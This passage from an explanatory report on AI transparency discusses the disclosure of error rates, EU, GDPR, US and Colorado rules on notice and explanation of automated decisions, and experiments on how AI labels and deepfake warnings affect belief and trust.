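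Cofone and Strandburg would therefore start disclosure with error rates, which reveal little that cheats or competitors could use. An overall rate can hide large differences between groups. A system that is right for 90% of people could be right for 97% of one group and 65% of another, if the second group makes up about 22% of the people.

The kind of error matters because an organisation may care about only one kind. Cofone and Strandburg cite an analysis of PredPol, a program that predicts crimes, in which 99.4% to 99.9% of predictions were false alarms. They argue that police departments complain when such a program misses a crime but have little reason to complain about false alarms, which burden other people.

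An organisation that could not justify suspicious errors would have to disclose more. It could not avoid this by saying that it had never measured its errors, because Cofone and Strandburg treat failure to measure errors as a warning sign in itself and a possible reason to ban the system.

The organisation would disclose different information to different audiences. The public could get the system's purpose, error rates and data sources, while an auditor or a court could examine the code in confidence. This would keep sensitive details from people who might misuse them. But an auditor can have a conflict of interest, especially if the company she examines pays her.

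The proposed warning would go off for some systems whose makers had done nothing wrong. As the COMPAS dispute showed, an imperfect tool must have unequal error rates of some kind if groups reoffend at different rates. These false alarms matter less if a disparity only prompts questions than if it counts as proof of discrimination, but someone still has to judge the answers.

The errors can also be impossible to calculate, as they were for Rotterdam's model. Cofone and Strandburg would accept estimates or, if there are none, figures on how decisions differ between groups. Those figures are easier to obtain, but they do not show whether the decisions were right.

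### Three gaps in rules on training data

Shen and colleagues examine rules that require developers of generative AI to describe their training data. They find three gaps between these rules and the protection people hope for.

The specification gap is the mismatch between a rule's aim and the information it requires. California's law, for example, makes a developer say whether its training data includes copyrighted works, but a novelist who wants to know whether it includes her novel would need to search the data. Likewise, an auditor who wants to know whether the data represents the population needs a large random sample or the full dataset rather than a summary. Even representative data would not guarantee a fair model, since developers' choices during training also affect fairness.

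The enforcement gap is the difference between what a rule requires and what anyone enforces. Shen and colleagues use food labels as their example because campaigners often ask for "nutrition labels" for AI. In 1994 the US food regulator tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped this kind of testing, and from 1998 to 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

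Claims about training data are harder to check than claims about vitamins, because a model can learn from a book without repeating it and can produce, word for word, a passage that was not in its training data. Developers also have a financial reason to disclose little. California can impose a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation, while a developer that admits using copyrighted books may face a much more expensive lawsuit.

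Even accurate information may change nothing, a problem called the impact gap. Consumers may not understand it, and those who object to training on copyrighted text have no alternative if every good model was trained on it. Organisations can also comply in ways that defeat the purpose of disclosure. After the US required labels to declare sesame, an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies risked less by declaring too much than too little. Similarly, a developer could say that its data "may include" personal information, which would leave everyone as uncertain as before.

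### The odds that disclosure helps a wronged person

These objections concern different steps between publishing information and correcting a wrong. Fung and colleagues call the process "a complex chain reaction". Hypothetical probabilities show why it often breaks down. Suppose a system has wronged 1,000 people, and each step can happen only if the earlier ones have.

| Step | Chance | People remaining |
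|---|---|---|
| The organisation publishes the information | 0.9 | 900 |
| The person notices it | 0.5 | 450 |
| She understands it | 0.5 | 225 |
| She can act on it | 0.3 | about 68 |
| Her action leads to redress | 0.5 | about 34 |

Four of the five odds are 50% or better, but multiplying all five gives an overall chance of 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 ≈ 0.034. Disclosure therefore helps about 3% of the people who need it.

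By the same calculation, a reform could make the most difference by enabling people to act on the information. A law that made publication certain would raise the number of people helped only from 34 to about 38. If every reader understood the information, the number would rise to about 68. If everyone who understood it could act on it, because they had enough time, free advice and an official with the power to change the decision, it would rise to about 113.

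The actual odds vary widely from case to case, and the calculation covers only redress. Disclosure could still deter misconduct or show respect for the other 966 people.

### One reader who acts for everyone

Now suppose that the same fault in the code harmed all 1,000 people, and that a journalist investigates it. Because she reads technical documents for a living, her chances of noticing and understanding the information might each be 0.9. With her newspaper's support, her chance of being able to act might be 0.6. If the other probabilities stay the same, her chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 ≈ 0.22.

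If the organisation then corrects every case, all 1,000 people benefit, including those who never knew anything was wrong. Counting the times the journalist fails, an average of about 219 people benefit, more than six times as many as before. The improvement comes from her better odds. With an ordinary victim's odds, she would help everyone about 3% of the time and nobody otherwise, which averages the same 34 people.

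Having several such readers also helps, because only one has to succeed. If the information is published and three journalists work independently, each has a 24% chance of success, and the chance that all three fail is about 43%. Allowing for the chance that the information is never published, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 51%. In practice their chances are linked, because a government that ignores one newspaper may ignore them all.

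This is why Shen and colleagues want disclosure rules to serve journalists, researchers and non-profit groups as well as consumers. New York City's hiring law, for example, makes employers publish tables of selection rates by sex and ethnicity. A job applicant can do little with such a table, but a researcher could use them to compare employers. Victims can also give investigators their first clue, as people did when they phoned Civio about Spain's energy discount.

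The advantage depends on a correction reaching everyone the error affects. Terry Carney's tribunal rulings against Robodebt helped the people who had appealed, but the department kept billing others by the same method.

Investigators also help much less when a mistake affects only one person. A journalist is unlikely to discover that a lender has recorded another customer's missed payments in an applicant's file. The applicant would recognise the mistake if she saw it, but she would have to notice the disclosure, understand it and find someone willing to correct her record.

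## What laws and courts require to be disclosed

The loan applicant whose file contains another customer's missed payments is more likely to see them if the law gives her the right to. Laws generally treat telling people that AI is in use and explaining its decisions as separate duties, so an organisation may have to do one but not the other. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes both duties, but to protect different people. Other rules cover information about a system as a whole. These include New York City's hiring law, laws that require developers of the most advanced models to report on safety, and the Spanish ruling on BOSCO's code.

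### Disclosure of use under the AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act requires disclosure in these situations:

- The maker of a chatbot or similar system must design it so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
- The maker of a system that generates sound, images, video or text must mark its output so that other software can recognise it as artificial.
- An organisation that uses AI to infer people's emotions, or to sort people by their bodily features, must tell those exposed to it.
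- An organisation that uses AI to make a deepfake (a realistic fake picture, recording or video) must say that it is artificial. The same applies to AI text published to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The law firm Reed Smith notes that nobody has to label content generated before then. Makers of AI generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, says this extension did not cover chatbots or deepfakes.

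People must receive the information no later than their first contact with the system. The Aer Lingus bot, which identified itself only if a customer asked, would now break this rule unless it was obvious to customers that it was a bot. The Zurich researchers behind the Reddit experiment might have relied on the Act's exemption for systems developed and used solely for scientific research.

Article 50 would not have helped Erin Kistler, who says that Eightfold's software scored her job application without her being told. Scoring an application involves no conversation or published content. Article 26 requires organisations to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. High-risk uses, listed in the Act's Annex III, include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review. But EU lawmakers have postponed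 this duty until 2 December 2027, so the AI Act does not yet entitle job applicants to know that software has scored them.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Under Article 86, a person can ask an organisation to explain a decision it made about her using the output of a system on the Annex III list. The decision must have legal effects or affect her about as seriously, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation then has to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

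Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies, adds that the duty falls on the organisation that uses the system, not its maker. The duty applies even if a person took part in the decision. It does not cover AI used as a safety component in roads, energy supplies and other critical infrastructure.

It is less clear whether anyone can use this right yet. In July 2026 European Union lawmakers amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) because the technical standards and national authorities for high-risk systems were not ready. The amendment postpones the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, which will apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 and to AI in certain regulated products from 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter and the amendment does not postpone it, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026.

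But the postponed sections include Article 6, which classifies the systems on the list as high-risk. A bank could argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 doesn't apply to any system before then. Article 13, which requires the software's maker to give customers the information they need to interpret the results, is also postponed. A bank could therefore have to give an explanation before the Act entitles it to the information it needs to write one. According to Data Protection Report, a blog on privacy law, the first case about the AI Act to reach the EU's highest court concerns a similar right to an explanation.

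Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system introduced before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If a bank introduces a credit model in 2027 and never redesigns it, the people it refuses may never be able to rely on Article 86. The amendment's preamble extends the exemption to further units of the same model sold after the date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design does not change.

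### Whether the GDPR gives a right to an explanation

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU data protection law that has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

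For such decisions, the GDPR also requires "meaningful information about the logic involved". Articles 13 and 14 require the organisation to provide this information around the time it obtains a person's data, and Article 15 lets the person request it later. Only recital 71, part of the preamble, mentions an explanation of the decision itself. Courts can use a recital to interpret the law, but a recital alone does not create a duty.

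Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi concluded in 2017 that the GDPR contained no right to have a particular decision explained. They pointed out that Article 22 lists the safeguards an organisation must offer but does not include explanation. Articles 13 and 14 apply before any decision exists, so they can require only a general account of how the system works. Article 15 uses the same words, including "envisaged consequences", which suggests consequences that have not yet happened. They inferred that it requires the same general account, even when a person asks after the decision.

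Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017). They argued that information is meaningful only if it means something to its recipient, who usually has no technical training, and that it should at least enable her to use her other rights, including the right to contest the decision. They also rejected a sharp division between explaining a system and explaining a decision, because a person who knows how a system works and what data it used can often work out its result.

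The dispute would hardly matter for the invented lender's simple formula, but it matters much more for a complex model, where a general account might reveal only that the model uses income and payment history. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had the stronger argument on wording, since the same phrase would normally mean the same thing in neighbouring articles, while Selbst and Powles had the stronger one on purpose, because it is hard to contest a decision without knowing what it was based on.

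### The refused phone contract

The EU's highest court largely sided with the argument from purpose in February 2025, in a case about a phone contract that would have cost €10 a month. An Austrian phone company had turned a customer down because of an automated assessment of her credit standing by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, according to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment. Yet her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case from Recent Developments in European Consumer Law.

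She complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to tell her about the logic involved. The company appealed, relying on an Austrian rule that protected trade secrets. It lost, but she still did not get the information. When she tried to enforce the decision, the court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice what the company had to provide.

One company scored her and another refused her, which might have left neither responsible for explaining an automated decision. The Court of Justice had addressed this problem in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it.

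In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the court began with the words "meaningful information". Some language versions of the GDPR emphasise that the information must be useful and others that it must be understandable, and the judges treated these meanings as complementary. They then looked at the GDPR's other rules on information, which require clear and plain language. Finally, they reasoned that Article 15 exists partly to help people use their right under Article 22 to contest a decision, and that people need an explanation to do so.

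The court therefore held that a company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data, so that the person can understand which of their data was used and how. Dun & Bradstreet could not meet this requirement with a general account of credit scoring, or with a post hoc explanation that did not accurately reflect how the data was used.

An ordinary applicant needs to know what happened in her own case. The invented lender would have to tell its applicant which figures it had used and that each missed payment had lowered her score by 8 points. Handing over a complex algorithm or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise or intelligible to most people.

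The court suggested that a company could also tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is called a counterfactual explanation. According to the press release, this "could" be appropriate, so companies may find other ways to explain a result. A counterfactual might not be enough by itself, since one about income would not tell the refused applicant that the lender had used the missed payments.

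A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much she may see. Under the ruling, a country cannot exclude access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, as Austria's rule had done. This weighing should not leave the person with no information.

This process gives trade secrets less protection than the Houston ruling on teachers' scores did. But Data Protection Report asks whether an authority will have the expertise to understand a scoring system, and how it will keep the secret safe. The applicant also has to wait for the outcome. It is also unclear what a company must do if it uses a model that even the model's developers cannot fully explain. The judgment helped the customer find out whether she had grounds to contest the assessment, but it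 did not give her a phone contract.

The ruling also doesn't cover many decisions in which people take part. In the Dutch benefits scandal, officials checked the applications that the model selected, so parents would have struggled to show that the decision to reclaim their allowance was solely automated. Article 86 does cover decisions with human involvement, but the tax office could have replied that it based its decision on a missing document rather than the model's output. Parents would have had a better chance using their GDPR rights to obtain a copy of their data and have mistakes corrected, which apply regardless of how a decision was made.

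### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rules that implement it, known as Regulation B, have required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. A lender must send the applicant its main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It does not have to mention AI, even if software made the decision. In Europe, a chatbot can be identified as AI without any further explanation.

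The reasons a lender gives must be specific and must accurately describe factors it considered, as the National Consumer Law Center (2026), which represents low-income consumers, explained in a letter to a congressional committee. A lender cannot just write that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or reach the necessary score. But the official commentary on Regulation B does not require lenders to say how or why a factor counted against an applicant. A lender can cite "length of residence" without saying whether she had lived at her address for too short a time, which is less than the Court of Justice asks for.

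Lenders also have some choice about how to identify the main reasons. The commentary allows them to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. The two methods can give different answers. Suppose the invented lender's averages are as follows:

| | Points from income | Points from missed payments |
|---|---|---|
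| Refused applicant | 30 | −16 |
| Average among those who only just passed | 35 | −4 |
| Her shortfall against them | 5 | 12 |
| Average among all applicants | 45 | −8 |
| Her shortfall against them | 15 | 8 |

Her main problem is the missed payments if she is compared with people who only just passed, but her income if she is compared with everyone. A lender that uses only two factors could easily list both. But the commentary suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, so when a lender uses dozens of factors, the choice of method can determine whether the letter mentions the one that contains an error.

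The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, issued two circulars about complex models. In the first, from 2022, it stated that a lender could not excuse a failure to give reasons by saying that its technology was too complicated to understand. In the second, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024), it stated that a lender using the sample form for refusals could not tick the nearest reason if it was not the real one. For example, if a model rejected someone because of her profession, "insufficient income" would probably not be an adequate reason.

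The agency withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. The withdrawal was not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*, but in August 2026 the National Consumer Law Center still described the circulars as rescinded. The law they interpreted did not change. FinRegLab (2026), a research organisation, likewise says that lenders using machine learning must give specific and accurate reasons. But lenders have lost the agency's worked examples and may conclude that the agency is less likely to enforce the rule.

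Bank supervisors have not filled the gap. In April 2026 they revised their guidance to banks on managing the risks of their models, but left out generative AI and AI agents, according to the campaign group Better Markets (2026). The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks, said that regulators planned to ask for information about how banks use these systems. It has since published a framework for supervising AI. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reported in late November that Better Markets had criticised the framework for not addressing loan refusals without clear reasons. The article relies on the group's own account. Even if the criticism is correct, banks must still give reasons for refusals.

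A separate change weakens protection against discrimination that a refusal letter cannot reveal. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that since 21 July 2026 the regulation has excluded the "effects test", a test of whether an apparently neutral practice disproportionately disadvantages one group. If a lender's use of payment histories unjustifiably excludes far more women than men, that effect is no longer grounds for a claim under the regulation.

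The duty to explain is also narrower outside lending. If a landlord or bank turns someone down because of a report from another company, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a notice that identifies that company. That person can then get a free copy of their file and dispute errors in it. According to the National Consumer Law Center, the notice does not have to give reasons for the decision, and many courts do not let people sue if they never receive it. The notice might not help the applicant in the loan example, because the lender itself added the missed payments to her file, and the report it bought could be correct.

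Bank customers can lose access to their money without an explanation. The National Consumer Law Center cites a 2022 order that required Wells Fargo to pay $160 million to more than a million people for wrongly freezing or closing accounts between 2011 and 2016, largely on the basis of an automated fraud detection system. An explanation could have helped a customer prove that a deposit was genuine, but she would also have needed someone at the bank to unfreeze the account quickly. The law also forbids banks from telling a customer that they have reported her to the authorities for suspicious activity.

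### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado's new AI law combines notice and explanation with a way to challenge a decision. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026 to replace the state's AI Act of 2024, which had not yet taken effect. According to Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules*, organisations must tell people before using automated technology in an important decision, keep records for three years, and give individual explanations in plain language. People can also correct their data and ask for meaningful human review.

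Colorado's law covers technology that "materially influences" a decision, so it can apply even if a person makes the final choice. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) quotes the definition of an adverse outcome, which includes reduced access to a service and a materially worse price or other important term. A low credit limit like the one David Heinemeier Hansson's wife received could therefore count, even though the bank had approved her.

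Under these duties, the applicant with someone else's missed payments on her record would know that software was involved, learn why the lender refused her, and be able to correct the record and ask a person to review the decision. The new law is less helpful for finding bias across many people, because its individual explanations would not provide the kind of comparison that exposed the bias in Amazon's recruiting tool. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that lawmakers dropped the earlier law's requirement to assess a system's impact after complaints of overregulation and pressure from the federal government.

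Colorado's replacement for its AI Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The state's attorney general must first adopt rules clarifying what organisations have to disclose, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay it further.

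### The duties compared

| Duty | Trigger | Recipient | Content | Way to change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50 (since 2 August 2026) | A chatbot, emotion recognition, a deepfake or certain AI text | The people who talk to the system, are exposed to it or see the content | That AI is involved | None |
| AI Act, Article 26 (from 2 December 2027) | Use of an Annex III system in decisions about people | The people affected | That the organisation uses the system | None |
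| AI Act, Article 86 (not postponed, but its present effect is disputable) | A significant decision based on the output of an Annex III system, and a request | The person affected | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | None in the article itself |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | A solely automated decision with significant effects, and a request for information | The person affected | Which data the organisation used, and the procedure and principles it actually applied | She can correct her data. If the decision rests on a contract or consent, she can also contest it before a person. |
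| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | A refusal of credit or similar adverse action | The applicant | The specific main reasons, sometimes only on request | None; the lender need not reconsider |
| US Fair Credit Reporting Act | An adverse decision based on another company's report | The person affected | Who supplied the report and how to get a free copy of the file | She can have errors in the file corrected, but the decision may stand |
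| Colorado's 2026 law (due on 1 January 2027) | An important decision that automated technology materially influences | The person affected | Notice beforehand, and a plain-language explanation of an adverse outcome | She can correct her data and ask for human review |

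## Experiments on telling people that AI was used

Lawmakers who require labels on AI content do so partly in the hope that people will treat it more carefully. Researchers have tested this by showing the same content to randomly assigned groups and changing only the stated origin, so a clear difference between the groups' answers probably comes from the label. People usually believe the label, but it often changes their judgement of the content less than lawmakers might expect.

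### Political arguments

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) asked 1,601 Americans how strongly they supported one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They answered on a scale from 0 to 100, read an AI-written message in favour of the policy, and answered again. One group was told that an "expert AI model" had written the message, another that a human policy expert had written it, and a third was not told who the author was.

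The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. Support rose 0.11 points more with the AI label than without it (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The label could have weakened the messages, but probably by no more than about 1.7 points, less than a fifth of their effect. Support rose about one point less with the AI label than with the human one, a difference that could also be due to chance. The labels did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

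Disbelief does not explain this result, because 92% of the people who saw an author label believed it. The one exception was older participants, who responded about 3 points less favourably to the AI label than to the human one.

The readers may not have made a mistake. The researchers had corrected the factual errors in the messages, and an argument for paying athletes is equally good whoever wrote it. The word "expert" may also have reassured people, and the researchers had chosen little-discussed policies on which few people had firm views. The policy messages relied on evidence and logic. A label might matter more for invented life stories like those in the Zurich researchers' Reddit comments, so this experiment cannot show whether a label would have protected the Reddit users.

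### Warnings on deepfakes

A viewer who knows that a filmed confession is fake should ignore it. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) used three preregistered experiments to test whether people do, publishing their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data.

In the first experiment, 75 Americans read a warning that a video was a deepfake and then watched it. It appeared to show a fictional local official, John Carter, admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. Another 100 people watched a version in which slot machine noise covered the incriminating words. Participants rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". The average rating was 0.87 in the warned group and −0.40 in the group that could not hear the confession.

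The second experiment, with 275 Americans, added groups who saw no warning, a general reminder that deepfakes exist, or a real video with an actor playing Carter. The third, with 223 people in the UK, used a fictional vegan influencer who confessed to eating meat. The table gives the share of each group who judged the person guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| Video | Warning | Official (second experiment) | Influencer (third experiment) |
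|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | None | 87% | 88% |
| Deepfake | General reminder | 63% | Not tested |
| Deepfake | "This video is a deepfake" | 47% | 56% |
| Real | None | 90% | 83% |
| Real | General reminder | 82% | Not tested |
| Real | "This video is a deepfake" (untrue) | 66% | 79% |
| Confession covered by noise | None | 10% | Not tested |

In the second experiment, 87% of viewers condemned Carter without a warning, and 10% did so without hearing him confess. The specific warning closed about half of that gap, but each group had only 34 to 48 people, so the true share could be quite different. Some viewers did not believe the warning, but this explains only part of the confession's remaining effect. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 warned viewers thought the video was a deepfake, and 28 of them still relied on it to find Carter guilty. The 52 seem to include people who answered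 only that it was "maybe" fake.

A more serious weakness of the experiments is that Carter did not exist. Participants may have judged the video as part of a story, as a film audience judges a fictional murderer guilty. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule this out, though they found no sign of it in participants' written reasons.

Some of the same researchers worked on *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), which reports two larger experiments with 1,250 people each in the UK. Participants read about an invented hit-and-run crash, and most then watched a deepfake witness accuse a politician of being the driver. A warning that the content was likely to be false lowered viewers' ratings of his guilt, but they still suspected him more than people who had only read about the crash. In the second experiment,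 some participants also heard that the witness had fraud convictions. Even together, the warning and this information only halved the video's effect, compared with an unwarned video that introduced her as a respected doctor.

Some of this lingering suspicion may be reasonable, because content that is "likely" to be false could still be true, and people who did not see the video had heard no accusation against the politician. Spearing and colleagues suggest another explanation. Viewers who discard the accusation have nobody left to blame for the crash, and they may prefer a doubtful culprit to none. If so, a warning might work better alongside a true account of what happened, although the researchers did not test this.

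Deepfakes can harm their targets even when viewers recognise the deception. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment in the United States and the Netherlands in which viewers largely recognised that videos of politicians were fake but still thought worse of the politicians. Clark and Lewandowsky conclude that platforms may need to remove malicious deepfakes instead of only labelling them.

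Mistaken warnings can protect people who are guilty. When the researchers told viewers that the real video of Carter was a deepfake, the share who condemned him because of it fell from 90% to 66%. A politician caught on camera could benefit similarly by calling a genuine recording fake, which scholars call the liar's dividend. The general reminder made viewers less willing to find Carter guilty, even when the video was real, although it did not make them more likely to think the video was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore advise against such reminders.

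### Whether a label helps people judge accuracy

A useful label would lower belief in false content but not in true content. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that an AI label lowered belief in both. They ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the US and the UK. In the first, Americans saw 16 news headlines, half of them true. People had written half of the headlines, and ChatGPT the rest.

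Labelling a headline as AI-generated lowered people's ratings of its accuracy and their willingness to share it by 2.66 percentage points. The label had this effect on both true and false headlines, even when a person had written them. Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's versions as slightly more accurate than the human ones, so the label itself made them suspicious.

The second experiment tested what people think the label "AI-generated" means. Some participants read that AI had only polished the text, others that it had written a first draft, and others that it had chosen the topic and written the whole article. The label lowered ratings only for people who read the last definition or no definition. Readers apparently assume the label means nobody supervised the software, and a label that said what the AI had done could avoid much of this suspicion.

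In an experiment in China, 433 participants read eight AI-written posts about food safety and disease, four true and four false, in the style of the social network Weibo. A red notice saying that AI had generated the content appeared at random. With the notice, participants rated true posts about 0.2 points less credible on a five-point scale and false posts more credible. The notice therefore made readers worse at telling true posts from false ones.

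The researchers suggest that people see machines as objective, which helps a false claim that sounds factual, but also as cold, which hurts a careful explanation. The notice may instead have made readers less sure of their own judgement. The researchers had chosen true posts that people found fairly credible and false posts that they found hard to believe. If the notice moved every rating towards the middle of the scale, it would lower the ratings of true posts and raise those of false ones, even if nobody considered AI objective.

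### Labels about origin and labels about falsity

Many AI-generated images mislead nobody, and people also fake images without AI, so labeling an image as AI-generated doesn't tell viewers whether it is misleading. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) compared labels calling an image AI-generated with labels calling it misleading, in two experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw a social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading.

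Every wording they tested reduced belief in the post's claims. In the first experiment, "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), "manipulated" by 0.27 and "false" by 0.23. The gap between "AI-generated" and "false" was small enough to be chance. In the second experiment, a label saying that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34. If answers follow a bell curve, about 56% of people who saw no label in the first experiment believed the post more than a typical person who saw the "AI-generated" label. For the combined label in the second experiment, the figure is about 63%.

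The plain AI label had no significant effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post. The wordings that did not mention AI reduced sharing and liking in the first experiment, but the effects were weaker in the second experiment. People often share things because they are funny or striking, so knowing that a picture is artificial may not put them off.

Altay and Gilardi found a larger difference with headlines. Marking false headlines as false lowered their ratings by 9.33 points, more than three times the effect of the AI label. They recommend that platforms mark false AI content as false, not just as AI-generated.

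Suppose a platform carries 1,000 AI-written posts, of which 50 are false. If it labels all 1,000 as AI-written and readers react as Altay and Gilardi's participants did, they will become slightly more doubtful of all of them, including the 950 true ones. If it labels only the false posts as false, readers will doubt those much more and have no new reason to doubt the rest. But someone first has to find the 50 false posts, whereas software can record a post's origin when it creates the text. A law that requires labels on AI content is therefore easier to apply to millions of posts than one that requires fact-checking, but less useful against falsehood.

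Wittenberg and colleagues warn that if a platform labels some AI images but misses others, viewers may take the unlabelled ones for authentic. Similarly, readers may assume that a post without a fact-checking warning has passed a check.

### Trust in people who admit using AI

Telling people that AI was used can also affect their opinion of whoever used it. *The transparency dilemma* (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona, reports 13 experiments in which participants judged people such as professors, analysts and job applicants, or organisations such as investment funds. In every experiment, participants trusted those who disclosed their use of AI less than those who did not.

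*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports some results from these experiments, which had more than 5,000 participants in total. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less. Trust still fell when people were told that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had checked it. The loss was smaller, but still present, among people with a good opinion of technology.

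In the grading experiment, students had less trust in a professor who had used AI than in one who had used a teaching assistant, according to Glessmer (2025), who discusses the study on her teaching blog. Admitting to having had help therefore does not by itself explain the loss of trust. Schilke and Reimann suggest that people expect certain work to come from human effort and see the use of AI as a breach of that expectation. In a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), they found that disclosure made a person's way of working seem less normal and made the person seem less committed and less authentic.

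The experiments do not show that this loss of trust is mistaken. A student who learns that software graded her essay may have good reason to worry that nobody read it properly. In that case, she can act on the disclosure, for instance by asking the professor to look at the essay again. But the same reaction is unfair to a professor who used AI carefully and graded as well as before.

News readers may be more forgiving. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared no disclosure, a one-line disclosure and a detailed account of AI's role in political and lifestyle articles. It concluded that not every disclosure creates this dilemma.

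### The incentive to stay silent

Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell further when somebody else revealed the use of AI than when the user disclosed it. People therefore keep more trust by disclosing their use of AI than by being caught, but those who think they will not be caught have a reason to say nothing.

Suppose the professor who loses 16% of her students' trust by disclosing her AI use would lose 30%, a figure invented for this example, if she stayed silent and were exposed. If the chance of exposure is one in ten, her expected loss from staying silent is 0.1 × 30% = 3%, much less than the 16% she would certainly lose by disclosing. Disclosure becomes the better choice only when the chance of exposure is above 16 ÷ 30, or about 53%.

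If two designers use AI equally well and only one discloses it, clients will trust that designer less, which gives the one who stays silent an advantage. Schilke and Reimann warn in their follow-up that this can encourage people to conceal their use of AI and can penalize those who follow a disclosure rule.

In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, making disclosure compulsory did not reduce the loss of trust, so a rule needs some other way to discourage people from hiding their AI use. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), they suggest that an employer could enforce a compulsory rule with tools such as AI detectors. Glessmer calls such detectors questionable. If a detector wrongly flagged a person's own work, she could suffer the larger loss of trust that comes with being exposed, although she had nothing to disclose. Schilke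 and Reimann also suggest making AI use a normal and accepted part of work, so that people lose less trust by admitting it. They say it is unclear whether the loss of trust will fade as AI becomes more common.

### Where the results agree and conflict

Across these experiments, people could be influenced by content even when they knew AI was involved. Readers kept their new opinions about policy, and many viewers kept relying on a confession they believed to be fake. The effect of AI labels on perceived accuracy varied. Labels made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the policy messages were, but they lowered belief in misleading images and in both true and false headlines. In China, they raised belief in false science posts.

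These experiments differed in content, label wording, country and year, and any of these differences could explain their conflicting results. For example, "expert AI model" sounds like a recommendation, while "detected as being generated by AI" sounds like a warning. To find the cause, researchers would need to vary the wording and the type of content in a single experiment, run in more than one country.

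All of these studies also provide more evidence about people's first reactions to labels than about the effects of seeing them regularly. Most participants saw one or a few messages and answered questions within minutes. They usually reported what they would share, which may differ from what they do share. The deepfake warnings appeared on their own before the video, whereas a real label competes for attention with everything else on the screen. Some of Wittenberg and colleagues' participants missed a label under a single post, and people scrolling through hundreds of posts would probably miss more.

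Researchers collected most of the data on labels and deepfakes between 2022 and 2024, when fewer people were familiar with AI. An experiment lasting a few minutes cannot show whether people who see AI labels every day will stop noticing them or will learn what they mean and use them better.

### A label that changes no belief

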